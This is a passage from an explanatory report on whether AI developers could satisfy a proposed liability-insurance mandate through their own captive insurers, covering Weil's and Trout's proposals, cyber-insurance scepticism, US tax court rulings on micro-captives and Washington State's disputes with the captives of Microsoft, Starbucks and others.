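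Insurers, by contrast, have a financial incentive to estimate a developer's risk accurately. An insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates the risk and charges too little, and the developer goes elsewhere if it overestimates the risk and charges too much. Because the insurer can lose money for as long as the policy runs, it also has a reason to keep monitoring the developer and to make further cover conditional on fixing any problems.

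Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. CSIS similarly cites the National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurance underwriters founded in 1896 and whose model safety codes state and local governments now routinely adopt.

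Weil proposes annual policies that cover everything an AI developer does. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer undertook a new frontier training run or decided to release a model's weights to the public. Insurers could base premiums on a model's training compute, its safety test results and how widely it is deployed, and charge more when they could not tell how dangerous a system was. A developer could then lower its premium by disclosing more about its systems. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed standard rules of conduct, but it would not need to judge which models were safe.

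Weil accepts that this would not work for the most extreme disasters. An insurer cannot lose more than it has, so a catastrophe costing trillions barely affects the premium. For those cases, Weil wants direct government oversight, and wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. Weil also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes.

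### Why the argument fails for a captive

Every step of Weil's argument depends on the insurer having its own money at stake. A pure captive has only its parent's.

Suppose a developer's $1 billion policy will produce claims averaging $40 million a year. An outside insurer that charges only $10 million can expect to lose $30 million a year, so it has good reason to estimate the risk accurately. A captive that charges $10 million can expect the same loss, but its parent, the developer, saves the same amount in premiums. The group is no better or worse off than if the captive had charged $40 million.

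A captive also doesn't risk losing business by charging too much, since its only customer is its owner. It could in principle refuse cover until the developer fixed a safety problem, but the developer controls the captive and could overrule it. If the law made the captive liable for a false risk assessment, as Weil suggests for insurers, the developer would end up paying for that too.

Outsiders would also be unable to judge a developer's risk from a captive's premium. Under Weil's proposal, a low premium suggests that somebody with money to lose has checked the developer and thinks it is fairly safe. A captive could set a low premium whatever the risk. The domicile's regulator might object if the captive was plainly running out of money, but that regulator would be the only outsider involved, and Weil's plan assumes that insurance regulators need no expertise in AI.

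A captive is even less independent of the developer than the IVOs Weil criticises, because the developer owns it outright. An IVO may be too eager to please the developers that hire it, but it is a separate business that can lose its reputation and its licence.

Weil also wants insurance to provide money when a court awards more than the developer is worth, which a captive funded entirely by the developer cannot do.

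The argument fails for a captive that keeps the risk. Much of it still holds if an unrelated reinsurer takes most of the risk, because that reinsurer has the incentives Weil describes.

Weil's essay does not mention captives or self-insurance. It calls for capital "adequate to the losses underwritten", which would rule out a captive holding $150 million against a $1 billion policy, but not one holding $1 billion of its parent's cash. Weil also compares the proposed mandate to existing rules that require drivers, contractors and nuclear operators to show they can pay for the harm they might cause. A rich developer could show this without an insurer.

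This looks more like a gap in the proposal than a flaw in the reasoning, because a mandate could exclude captives that keep the risk. Weil says linking verification to insurance would take only an amendment to the FRONTIER Act. Whether a captive qualified would depend on how that amendment was worded. If it made insurers meet the bill's existing test for IVOs, a captive would fail, because a company owned by an AI developer is not independent of the AI industry. The bill also bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. If the amendment only required developers to carry a certain amount of liability insurance, neither rule would apply to the insurer, and a captive might well qualify.

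### Trout's prediction: large developers would insure themselves

Unlike Weil, Trout discusses captives directly. In the 2025 paper, Trout imagines a badly designed mandate. It is broad, applying to many developers and the businesses using their models, and covering all sorts of harm, including small and frequent accidents. It is shallow, since the required limit is only about $100 million and insurers may exclude many risks. It is also permissive, accepting almost any insurer, including a captive.

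Trout expects outside insurers to sell this kind of cover. Uncertainty about the risk would push their prices up, but their wish to gain customers and claims data in a new market would push prices down. Most would put only modest effort into studying the risk beforehand and wait to see what claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, wherever the law allowed.

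The largest firms would not need these insurers. Trout predicts that companies such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft would "simply self-insure through their pure captives". This is untested because no AI mandate exists, but Trout notes that large companies often use captives to meet requirements for workers' compensation insurance, which covers employees hurt on the job.

A captive would do little to address the reasons Trout thinks AI developers take too little care. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) explains those reasons more plainly than the earlier paper.

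People and young organisations tend to neglect unlikely but severe dangers, and start-up culture rewards optimism. Competition makes this overconfidence worse, because the developer most willing to push ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. An outside insurer can disagree with the developer about the risk and set its premium accordingly, but a captive would probably rely on its parent's view.

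AI developers are competing for a market that might be worth trillions of dollars, and whoever gets ahead may take most of it. A developer that delays for safety testing could fall behind. An outside insurer gains nothing if its customer wins, so it has less reason to accept the extra danger of skipping that testing. A captive shares the developer's incentive to accept the danger because the developer owns it.

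Suppose a safety research project costs $30 million and would cut expected losses by $10 million at each of five developers. The project is worth $50 million in total, but no single developer will pay for it, because each would gain only $10 million. An insurer that covered all five would gain a net $20 million by funding it. A captive that covers only its parent would gain the same $10 million as its parent, so it would not fund the project either.

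After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, public opposition held back the whole nuclear industry. A disaster at one AI developer could likewise damage the reputation of all of them, yet each would prefer the others to pay for preventing it. An insurer with customers across the industry would care more about this shared risk than one developer's captive would.

The last two points assume an insurer with a large share of the market. If five competing insurers each covered one developer, none of them would gain enough to fund the $30 million project either. Trout recognises this problem, and so prefers a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. Allowing captives would therefore do the least harm to safety research in the competitive market that a permissive mandate would produce.

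Trout also argues that a captive can ignore its credit rating. Firms such as AM Best grade insurers on their ability to pay claims. An ordinary insurer that takes on too much risk may be downgraded and lose customers who want a safe insurer. A captive does not sell to the wider market, so if its parent wants it to take a risk that the market considers unwise, it can do so and accept the downgrade. The domicile's solvency rules still apply, but they set only a minimum, and the need for a good rating pushes ordinary insurers to stay well above it.

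Some captives do seek ratings, presumably because a good one helps their parents deal with lenders, reinsurers or the licensed insurers that front for the captives. But a captive that sells a policy directly to its parent, under a law that doesn't require a rating, has no such reason to seek one.

### What would happen to smaller developers

Trout warns that captives would leave smaller competitors uninsured or paying exorbitant premiums. This warning is more convincing if the mandate requires a large amount of cover than if it requires a small amount. If insurers compete to sell $100 million of cover, as Trout expects, smaller developers should be able to buy it, though the price is uncertain.

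A required limit of $2 billion would make the problem much worse. Anthropic could put $2 billion into a captive using about 1.5% of the $131 billion it has on hand, but a start-up could not fund one and would need an outside policy. That policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year at 6% to 10% of the limit, the rate Trout estimates for smaller amounts of catastrophe cover, and Trout doubts insurers would offer limits that high at all. The start-up might have to stop developing frontier models, while its largest competitors carried on with no outside insurer checking them. If the biggest customers all used captives, insurers would also have less reason to build expertise in AI.

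A regulator could soften this by requiring less cover from smaller developers, which Trout also suggests.

Trout's employer, an AI insurance firm, could gain from a rule that kept large developers from using captives. Trout says the company did not fund the research, which was finished before he joined. The outcome he prefers, a mutual owned by the developers, would not obviously benefit his employer either. The prediction that large companies would use captives is also plausible without relying on Trout's judgment, because many of them already have one.

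### The sceptics' case

Weil and Trout both assume that an outside insurer would be useful. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt this, based on more than two decades of cyber insurance. Their article does not discuss captives, but if they are right, a developer that uses a captive avoids less scrutiny than it might seem.

Cyber insurers struggled to find out how often attacks happened, because companies had no general duty to report them and often didn't. The data insurers did collect went out of date as attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

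Insurers also found it hard to tell a careful company from a careless one. They mostly relied on long questionnaires, which missed important details such as how a company had set up its encryption. More thorough inspections could annoy customers and drive them to competitors. Premiums therefore depended mainly on a company's revenue and industry, and spending more on security did little to reduce them.

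Insurers also didn't know which safeguards worked best, partly because the lawyers they supplied to manage a customer's response to an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case the record was used in court. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers often helped customers limit their legal liability without making them much safer. They expect the same for many AI risks, which are more varied than cyber risks and harder to observe. They would prefer that governments require companies to report risks and incidents, as SB 53 does.

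An insurer that cannot check its customers may make them less careful. Take again the $4 million precaution that halves a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of harm, but suppose the developer has enough cash to pay for all of the harm. If the developer bears its own losses, directly or through a captive, the precaution is worth buying. If it has full cover from an outside insurer that sets premiums by revenue alone, the precaution saves it nothing because the premium stays the same.

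This matters most for the richest developers, which are also the most likely to use captives. They can pay a $1 billion claim today, so they already have a financial reason to avoid one. A mandate that forced them to buy outside cover could weaken that reason without adding much to replace it.

### How far the objection goes

The calculation above assumes that the developer knows its true risk. If it believes the chance of disaster is 0.1% instead of 1%, the precaution seems worth only $500,000 a year, and the developer won't pay $4 million for it. An outside insurer with a more realistic view of the risk could refuse to sell cover until the developer took the precaution, even without calculating an exact price. Cyber insurers, for example, now commonly insist on multi-factor authentication, where users need more than a password to log in.

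Crude pricing can also help. Trout points out that if premiums rise with the scale of a developer's operations, the developer pays more for deploying its models more widely. That gives it some reason to slow down, even if the insurer cannot measure how safe each model is. A captive's premium has no such effect, since the money stays within the developer's corporate group.

Cyber insurers may also be getting better at their job. According to Trout, they have begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on annual questionnaires, though Schwarcz and Wolff say that many insurers still use questionnaires. Neither article measures how much scanning has reduced successful attacks. AI models may be easier to inspect than nuclear reactors in one way, because testers can attack a model to look for weaknesses much more cheaply than they could test a reactor to destruction.

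The disagreement is sharpest over catastrophes. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to be wary of them, since one failure could affect a huge number of customers at once. Trout agrees that insurers will avoid such risks if they can, but argues that they study them closely once they have a lot of money at stake. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated one in 20,000 years. Trout says the insurers' estimate was roughly right.

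The nuclear example shows that insurers can estimate a rare risk well with little data. It is weaker evidence that they make an industry safer, because governments also regulate nuclear plants strictly, and the effects of insurance and regulation are hard to separate. AI models also change far faster than reactors. Schwarcz and Wolff's objection therefore remains strong against a mandate that relies on ordinary, competing insurers to make developers safer.

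The case for allowing captives is much weaker when it comes to compensating victims. An outside insurer that never inspects a developer can still pay victims if the developer goes bankrupt, but a pure captive can pay only what its parent has left in it. The case is strongest when the required limit is around $100 million and the developer has tens of billions in cash. Victims would almost certainly be paid, and an outside insurer with so little at stake might not inspect the developer closely anyway. The case is much weaker when the required limit is in the billions and the developer could be bankrupt by the time claims arrive.

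## Tax court cases on small captives: when a policy is not insurance

US courts have been deciding since the 1970s whether captives' policies count as insurance for tax purposes, though lawmakers have not yet had to decide whether such a policy would satisfy an AI insurance mandate. The tax question arises because a business can deduct insurance premiums from its taxable income but not money it sets aside for its own future losses.

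Suppose a company makes $5 million before paying for insurance. If it pays a $1 million premium to an outside insurer, it owes tax on $4 million. If it puts the $1 million in a savings account in case of a fire, it owes tax on the full $5 million. A company that pays the $1 million to its own captive will claim to have bought insurance. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may reply that the company has only moved its savings. The tax code does not define insurance, so judges have had to define it.

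### The four-part test

The courts' definition of insurance goes back to the US Supreme Court's *Helvering v. Le Gierse* (1941). A month before she died, an 80-year-old woman bought a life insurance policy and an annuity from the same company, without a medical examination. The policy cost $22,946 and would pay $25,000 at her death. The annuity cost $4,179 and would pay her $589.80 a year for life. Her estate claimed the tax exemption for life insurance, but the Court refused it because the risks of the two contracts cancelled out. An early death would cost the company money on the policy and save it money on the annuity. In effect, she had deposited $27,125 at about 2% interest, and the company returned most of it when she died.

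The Court reasoned that insurance involves shifting risk and distributing it. Later courts turned this into a test with four parts.

The arrangement must cover an insurable risk, which is a loss that may or may not happen. Hail damage to a roof qualifies, but replacing a worn-out roof is an ordinary business expense because every roof eventually wears out.

Insurance also requires risk shifting, which means that the loss falls on the insurer and not on the policyholder. Suppose a company worth $10 million has a $1 million fire. If an outside insurer pays for the damage, the company is still worth $10 million. If the company's own captive pays, the company receives $1 million, but its shares in the captive lose $1 million in value, so the company is worth $9 million.

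Risk distribution means the insurer covers enough independent risks to make its total losses fairly predictable. An insurer of 10,000 buildings in different places, each with a 1% yearly chance of burning down, should expect about 100 fires a year, and the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. An insurer of one building cannot predict its yearly losses this closely.

Finally, the arrangement must be insurance in the commonly accepted sense. Judges look at whether the captive behaves like an insurer, with enough capital, clear policies, reasonable premiums and a proper claims process. A captive that charged $100,000 for cover that outside insurers sell for $5,000 would probably fail this test.

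### Why small captives end up in court

Many of the disputed captives are small because small insurers get an extra tax break. In 2009 and 2010, an insurer with no more than $1.2 million a year in premiums could choose to pay tax only on its investment income. Congress later raised the limit to $2.2 million, adjusted for inflation. A captive that uses this tax break is often called a micro-captive. The business deducts its premium, and the captive pays no tax on it. An owner taxed at 35% who moves $1 million into a captive this way saves $350,000 and still controls the $1 million.

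Businesses usually want low premiums. But the owners of a micro-captive have a strong incentive to set premiums as high as possible, as the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, pointed out in *Reserve Mechanical Corp. v. Commissioner* (2022).

### The Avrahamis' captive

The US Tax Court's *Avrahami v. Commissioner* (2017) was the first case about this tax break to reach trial. Benyamin and Orna Avrahami owned three jewellery stores and three shopping centres in Arizona, and in 2006 they spent just over $150,000 on insurance. In November 2007 they set up Feedback Insurance Company on the Caribbean island of St Kitts, with Mrs Avrahami as its only shareholder. Their businesses deducted more than $1.1 million in insurance costs for 2009 and more than $1.3 million for 2010. They also kept their ordinary policies, which cost less than $90,000 a year.

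Feedback mostly covered risks that the ordinary policies left out, some of them strange. The company that ran the jewellery stores paid $86,000 in 2009 for cover in case Mr or Mrs Avrahami left the business, even by choice. It paid another $75,000 for cover against extra tax bills if the IRS rejected its tax returns. One of the property companies paid for cover against construction defects, although it was not building anything.

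An actuary calculated the premiums, but Celia Clark, the lawyer who designed the arrangement, gave him a target of $1.2 million a year, the maximum for the tax break. For 2011 the actuary first proposed premiums of $899,000 for the policies that Feedback sold directly to the Avrahamis' businesses. Clark reminded him that the target for those policies was $840,000, and he lowered the policy limits until the premiums totaled $835,000.

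Feedback insured only three or four related companies, which was too few to distribute risk, so Clark used a pool. She told clients that a captive would qualify if 30% of its premiums came from unrelated businesses, a figure she took from earlier cases.

The pool worked through a company called Pan American, which the jewellery company paid $360,000 a year for terrorism insurance. In 2009 Pan American sold such policies to 103 policyholders and passed all of the risk to 85 captives that belonged to Clark's clients. Feedback agreed to pay 1.797% of any losses. In return it received $360,000, the same amount the jewellery company had paid, plus interest. On paper, a third of Feedback's premiums for 2009 came from outsiders, but the Avrahamis' own money had come back to their captive.

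The pool carried very little risk. Its policies covered only a certified act of terrorism that caused more than $100 million in losses, and excluded attacks in any city with more than 1.5 million residents. The actuary knew of no event that would have qualified. Yet Pan American charged about 80 times as much per dollar of cover as the jewellers' ordinary insurer did for terrorism. Part of the difference was for covering chemical and biological attacks, which the ordinary policy excluded.

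Pan American might not have been able to pay a claim. It had promised up to $308 million of cover, but by July 2010 it held only about $500,000 of the premiums for it. It would have had to collect the rest of a payout from dozens of small captives. Mr Avrahami testified that he would "freak out" if Feedback lost money in the pool.

For more than five years, nobody made a claim on Feedback's own policies. In January 2013, while auditing the couple, the IRS sent them documents noting that Feedback had collected almost $3.9 million by the end of 2010 and paid no claims. The first claims arrived two months later. By the time of the trial, Feedback had paid five claims, including one for almost $49,000 in Tax Court litigation costs.

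Meanwhile, most of Feedback's money had gone back to the family's interests. At the end of 2010, loans to related parties made up more than 65% of its assets. In March 2010 it lent $1.5 million, unsecured, to a land company that belonged on paper to the couple's three children, who all testified they knew nothing about it. Two days later the couple moved $1.5 million from the land company into their own bank account. In December Feedback sent another $200,000 directly to Mrs Avrahami.

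St Kitts law required the regulator's written approval for such loans. Nobody asked for it, and the regulator did not learn of the loans until 2014. Feedback had no injured third parties relying on its money, unlike the captives of the Steward and Prospect hospital groups, which could not pay injured patients.

The judge ruled that Feedback had not sold insurance. Its own policies covered three stores, about 35 employees and three commercial properties, all in the Phoenix area, which were too few to distribute risk. The IRS's expert thought a captive would need to insure at least 35 related companies, and even the Avrahamis' experts put the minimum at 12. The pool did not distribute Feedback's risk either, because Pan American was not a genuine insurance company. Feedback also failed the fourth part of the test because its premiums were unreasonable, its policies were unclear and it did not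 operate like an insurer. The judge therefore did not need to rule on the other two parts.

The Avrahamis' businesses lost their deductions, but the couple paid no penalties for claiming them. The judge ruled more leniently on the loans, accepting that $1.2 million of the $1.5 million repaid a genuine loan that Mr Avrahami had made to the land company in 2007.

### Reserve Mechanical, Syzygy and later cases

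In *Reserve Mechanical*, the appeals court endorsed the same four-part test. Peak Mechanical, an Idaho firm with 17 employees, sold and repaired mining equipment and had been paying about $100,000 a year for ordinary insurance. It kept those policies and also paid more than $400,000 a year to Reserve, a captive in Anguilla with the same two owners. Reserve joined a pool of about 50 captives, all under the same manager, and the pool sent back exactly what Peak had paid in. The pool's cover started only once a business had at least two large losses, so it would have paid nothing for a single catastrophe.

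Unlike Feedback, Reserve paid a large claim during the years in dispute, giving Peak $339,820 for losing business from a major customer. This did not persuade the Tenth Circuit that the policies were insurance, because the record contained no supporting documents from Peak and no evidence that Reserve had investigated the claim. The owners also argued that if Peak's payments were not premiums, they must be tax-free investments in Reserve. The judges disagreed, and Reserve owed 30% tax on the money. They added that a similar pool might be legitimate if it covered real risks at sensible prices.

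The IRS won again in *Syzygy Insurance Co. v. Commissioner* (2019), which seems to have confirmed this line of cases more than changed it. The US Tax Court (2021) then ruled against the Caylor family, whose construction group had usually spent about $60,000 a year on insurance before it began paying a captive another $1.2 million a year. The US Tax Court's *Swift v. Commissioner* (2024) ruled for the IRS again, citing *Syzygy*, *Avrahami* and *Reserve Mechanical* in support. The US Tax Court's *Patel v. Commissioner* (2024), decided in March, had the same result.

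### Captives that passed the test

Courts do accept captives that insure real risks at realistic prices. The US Tax Court accepted one in *Rent-A-Center, Inc. v. Commissioner* (2014), a case about a chain that rented out furniture and electronics. The chain's Bermuda captive, Legacy, covered employee injuries, vehicle accidents and general liability. An outside insurer estimated that it would charge about $3 million more than Legacy for the same cover. An independent firm checked the claims, and Legacy paid them throughout.

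Legacy insured only companies in its parent's group, but it still distributed risk. Those companies had at least 2,600 stores, 14,000 employees and 7,000 vehicles, and a delivery driver's crash in Texas did not make a crash in Ohio more likely, so Legacy's total losses were fairly predictable.

An AI developer's captive might struggle with this part of the test, because one flaw in a model could cause thousands of claims at once.

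The judges found it harder to agree on risk shifting. Courts have generally held that a parent cannot shift risk to its own captive if the captive has little or no outside business, for the reason the $10 million example shows. They have accepted some captives that also insure many outsiders, such as the U-Haul rental group's captive in *AMERCO* (1991). The US Tax Court noted in *Avrahami* that more than half of that captive's premiums came from unrelated parties. Legacy had no outside customers, but Rent-A-Center's stores belonged to subsidiaries that owned no shares in Legacy. When Legacy paid a claim, the loss fell on Legacy and its parent rather than on the subsidiary, and the majority held that this was enough to shift the risk. The IRS had argued that a group's companies were one "economic family" that could not insure itself, but it gave up that theory in 2001. Judge Lauber, dissenting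 in *Rent-A-Center*, objected that Legacy had no outside owners and insured no outside risks.

The majority's view makes sense if each subsidiary is a separate taxpayer with its own balance sheet. It also means risk shifting can happen without any risk transfer, because the parent can supply all the money that pays the claim.

The IRS also objected that the parent had guaranteed up to $25 million of Legacy's obligations. The US Tax Court replied that the guarantee cost the insured subsidiaries nothing. Its only purpose was to help Legacy meet Bermuda's solvency rules. The parent never paid anything under it and cancelled it in 2006.

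In *Securitas Holdings, Inc. v. Commissioner* (2014), the US Tax Court reached a similar result nine months later. Securitas, a Swedish security company, insured its US businesses through a captive in Vermont, which passed the risk to another insurer in the Securitas group. According to Bryan Cave's *Tax Court Holds Captive Insurance Arrangement Qualifies as Insurance* (2014), the court held that a parent's guarantee does not by itself prevent risk shifting, and that judges should count independent risks rather than companies. The captive covered more than 300,000 employees, so it easily met that standard. Securitas could deduct $88 million (Captive International's *Securitas wins big for captives* (2014)), although its own group still carried the risk.

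### The Treasury's 2025 rules

Taking small captives to court one at a time is slow, so the Treasury tried to make suspicious ones report themselves. The IRS's *Micro-Captive Listed Transactions and Micro-Captive Transactions of Interest* (2025) took effect on January 14, 2025. The rules apply to captives that use the small-insurer tax break and are at least 20% owned by the insured businesses, their owners or related people. They require the captive's participants and advisers to report the arrangement, but they do not settle whether a premium is deductible.

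Under the rules, two features are warning signs. One is financing, in which the captive lends money back to the insured business or its owners, or transfers money to them in some other untaxed way. The other is a low loss ratio, meaning that the captive spends a small share of its premiums on claims. A captive that collects $10 million in premiums and spends $2 million on claims has a loss ratio of 20%.

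A captive that has made loans to related parties and has a loss ratio below 30% over ten years is a "listed transaction", the category for tax avoidance. The draft rules set that threshold at 65%, according to EY's *Final regulations on micro-captive transactions identify listed transactions and transactions of interest* (2025). A captive that has made such loans, or whose loss ratio is below 60%, is a "transaction of interest", which the IRS considers potentially abusive. A company that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $200,000 for a listed transaction and $50,000 for a transaction of interest, according to the law firm Flaster Greenberg. Feedback would have shown both signs of a listed transaction in 2010, when its loss ratio was zero and most of its assets were on loan to related parties.

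The IRS first imposed these reporting duties in a 2016 notice, and CIC Services, a captive manager in Tennessee, sued. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead in 2021, and in 2022 a judge struck the notice down, partly because the IRS had not asked for public comments. The IRS then followed the full procedure to issue the 2025 rules. CIC Services sued again and lost before the same judge in 2026 (Insurance Business' *Same judge, different outcome*).

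In April 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down the listed-transaction category in a case brought by Drake Plastics. Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. District Court Vacates IRS Listed Transaction Rule for Micro-Captive Insurance Arrangements* (2026) explains that the IRS had no evidence that most captives meeting its criteria avoided tax. The judge upheld the transaction-of-interest category, and another Texas judge also upheld it in June (Captive International's *IRS micro-captive 'transaction of interest' rules upheld in Ryan LLC case* (2026)). CIC Services has appealed its own loss, according to Accounting Today's *Court rules micro-captives not listed transactions*, so a higher court may still rule on the IRS rules as a whole.

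A low loss ratio is weak evidence of abuse when the cover is for catastrophes, as much of an AI developer's would be. If a captive insures only against a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year, it has about a 90% chance of paying no claims for ten years, even if its premiums are fair. Loans from the captive to its owners are better evidence, and they also leave less cash to pay victims.

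These rules would not affect the largest AI developers, because a captive that charged $50 million for a $1 billion policy would be far too big for the small-insurer tax break.

### Why the tax test does not protect victims

Judges in these cases decide who owes tax, so a captive can lose in the Tax Court and keep its licence. St Kitts had licensed Feedback, and the US Tax Court accepted that Feedback met the island's minimum capital requirement even though it had lent money to related parties. An AI insurance mandate that accepted a policy from any licensed insurer might have accepted one from Feedback. State premium taxes, the issue for Microsoft's captive in Washington State, also follow separate rules.

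Legacy, Rent-A-Center's captive, shows that a captive can pass the tax test and still depend heavily on its parent. According to figures in the US Tax Court ruling, the parent's guarantee made up about four-fifths of the capital Legacy reported for 2003, but the court read the guarantee as not covering Legacy's obligations to pay claims under its policies. Legacy also bought Rent-A-Center shares, which Bermuda's regulator let it count as assets. If Rent-A-Center had gone bankrupt, those shares would have lost most or all of their value just when injured people needed Legacy to pay.

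Those people had some protection because outside insurers covered losses above Legacy's share, up to about $75 million. The majority did not rely on that coverage when it found that risk had shifted, so a captive without outside coverage might pass the same test.

A company can also lose its deduction even when victims are well protected. In *Malone & Hyde* (1995), an outside insurer issued the policy and passed the first $150,000 of each claim to a captive that had only $120,000 of capital. The parent promised to reimburse the insurer if the captive could not pay. An appeals court ruled that the premiums passed to the captive were not for insurance, because the parent had kept the risk. An AI developer that guaranteed a thinly funded captive behind a licensed insurer could lose its deduction for the same reason, but the insurer would still owe victims the full amount of the policy.

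## Microsoft's captive in Washington State: what choosing a domicile achieves

Microsoft is based in Redmond, Washington, but it chose Arizona as the domicile of its captive, Cypress Insurance Company, which got its licence there in 2008. In 2018 Washington's insurance commissioner ordered Cypress to stop doing business in the state. Cypress settled for less than $1 million and continued operating. The dispute was about licences and tax, and hardly addressed whether Cypress could pay a large claim.

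### What a domicile decides

The domicile sets a captive's minimum capital. For a pure captive, it is $250,000 under both the Vermont General Assembly's *Minimum capital and surplus; letter of credit* and the Arizona Legislature's *Minimum capital and surplus; letter of credit; borrowed surplus*, though Arizona requires half as much from a captive that only sells reinsurance. *Captive Insurance Study* (Chansky, Brophy and colleagues, 2021), which Washington State commissioned from the consulting firm Milliman, lists 29 US jurisdictions with the same minimum. Nebraska's was $100,000 and Virginia's was $4 million.

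A captive with $250,000 in capital could pay 0.025% of a $1 billion claim. Regulators can ask for more, and Chansky and colleagues say most captives hold far more than the minimum. How much more is largely a matter of judgment. According to a Marsh flyer (2016), Vermont had no formal solvency ratio, only a benchmark of $1 in capital for every $5 of premium that the captive keeps after reinsurance.

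That benchmark suits a captive that pays for thousands of small injuries, because its claims each year will be fairly close to its premium, but it is a bad guide to how much capital a captive needs to cover a catastrophe. If a captive charges $50 million for a $1 billion policy and buys no reinsurance, it would need $10 million of capital under the benchmark. With the premium, it would have $60 million, enough to pay 6% of a full claim. A Vermont regulator would probably require more capital before approving such a policy, but the owner could then try another domicile.

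The domicile also decides which assets a captive can count. Vermont accepts a letter of credit in place of cash, and Bermuda let Rent-A-Center's captive count shares in its own parent. Arizona allows loans between a captive and its parent's other companies, according to *Arizona* (2025), a flyer from SRS, a firm that manages captives. Shares in the parent and loans to its other companies are not worth much once the parent is bankrupt.

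Some domiciles check captives less often than others. Chansky and colleagues report that US domiciles typically require audited accounts every year and examine a captive's finances every three to five years. The Arizona Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions advertises that pure captives face no routine examination and that small companies may not need an annual audit.

Most US domiciles also tax captives' premiums much less than ordinary insurers' premiums. The table shows the yearly tax on a $50 million premium at the rates in the Milliman study. A captive can owe Washington's tax as well as its domicile's.

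| Who charges | Rate | Charge on $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, as domicile | Flat fee | $5,500 |
| Vermont, as domicile | 0.38% on the first $20 million, then less | $152,000 |
| Washington, on risks in the state | 2% | Up to $1 million |
| US government, on premiums to a Bermuda or Cayman captive that pays no US income tax | 4% | $2 million |

Chansky and colleagues write that the 4% federal tax seldom matters to US companies and that regulation outside the United States is very similar to regulation in American domiciles. Bermuda and the Cayman Islands are the largest offshore domiciles for captives that insure US companies. Of the 47 captive owners in the study's survey of Washington companies, 22 had domiciled their captives offshore, 19 had chosen the United States or its territories, and six did not say.

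Domiciles compete for captives mainly because captives bring work for local accountants, lawyers and actuaries. Delaware estimated in 2016 that its captive industry supported 2,537 jobs and added almost $109 million in income, but only a little over $5 million in tax revenue. Many domiciles also require a yearly board meeting in the state. This gives directors a chance to see the Grand Canyon, says one enthusiast in the trade profile *Arizona Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions*.

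This competition is most worrying when people outside the company depend on the captive's money, because the domicile gets the jobs, while the people who might go unpaid, such as the injured patients of the Steward and Prospect hospital chains, probably live elsewhere.

### The order against Cypress

When the dispute began, a Washington company could lawfully buy most insurance either from a state-licensed insurer or through a surplus line broker, a licensed intermediary who places cover with unlicensed insurers and pays the state's 2% premium tax. Microsoft had instead bought policies directly from Cypress, an unlicensed insurer.

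The May 2018 *Order to Cease and Desist* from Washington's Office of the Insurance Commissioner describes Cypress as a pure captive that insured only Microsoft and companies Microsoft owned or managed. Four of Cypress's five directors appeared to be Microsoft employees. The office calculated that Cypress had collected $71,194,935 in premiums since 2013 and owed 2% of that, or $1,423,898.70, in tax. It told Cypress to stop selling insurance in Washington, but let it honour policies already issued.

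All the violations the office listed concerned licences, soliciting customers or unpaid tax. It did not accuse Cypress of having too little capital or failing to pay a claim.

Cypress settled in August for $876,820. It paid $573,905 in tax and $302,915 in interest and penalties, but no fine, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Microsoft's captive insurer settles license, tax issues for $877K*. By then the office had counted more than $91 million in premiums since 2008. At 2%, the tax Cypress paid corresponds to less than $29 million of premium, under a third of the total. Most likely, Washington taxed only the premium for risks inside the state. According to the original order, the liabilities Cypress insured were only partly in Washington.

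From July 2018, Cypress's new policies went through a surplus line broker. This gave Washington its tax and a small check on solvency, since a broker must not knowingly use a financially unsound insurer. It did not make Washington the captive's regulator. The risk also stayed with Microsoft unless Cypress bought reinsurance.

Commissioner Mike Kreidler called captives "a gray area in state law" and said this was the first case to test them. Tom Jones, a lawyer at McDermott Will & Emery, did not expect other states to follow Washington. He told a conference in Vermont that Washington had never appreciated captives because, unlike about three dozen other states, it had no captive law (*Microsoft Settles, Washington Asks Captives To "Pay Their Fair Share"* (2018)).

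### Costco, Alaska Air and Starbucks

In December 2018 Kreidler offered lower fines and penalties to captives that reported themselves. The amounts would rise every six months from July 2019 and reach the maximum for any captive that had not come forward by June 30, 2020. Sixteen captives had reported themselves by the end of 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *Washington Tells Captives for Starbucks, Alaska Air to Stop Insuring Risk* (2019).

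Costco's captive, NW Re, was one of them. Since 2000 it had reimbursed Costco for deductibles on liability and workers' compensation claims, which are the part of each loss that Costco itself paid. In March 2019 it paid $3.6 million, about two-thirds of which was back tax (Insurance Journal).

The captives owned by Alaska Air and Starbucks contested Kreidler's orders by asking for hearings. Alaska Air's captive, ASA Assurance, held a Hawaii licence and had collected $91 million in premiums. Kreidler ordered it to pay more than $2.5 million, including a $100,000 fine. Starbucks's captive, Olympic Casualty, held a Vermont licence and had collected $633.4 million in premiums since 2008. In December 2019 Kreidler ordered it to pay $22.8 million in tax, interest and penalties, plus a $1.1 million fine.

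The bills were so large partly because of how the office decided where a risk was located. In both cases the tax came to about 2% of the whole premium, though Starbucks has shops and employees all over the country. Many of the policies at issue reimbursed a parent company for losses it had already covered. The office reasoned that such a policy insures a financial loss, and that a company headquartered in Washington suffers that loss there, even if the employee who got hurt was in Texas.

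Starbucks replied that a captive is a form of self-insurance, so the office had no "legitimate interest in regulating" companies that insure their own risks. It also argued that if any state had authority over Olympic, it was Vermont (*Starbucks Disputes Captive Premium Taxes Levied by Washington State* (2019)).

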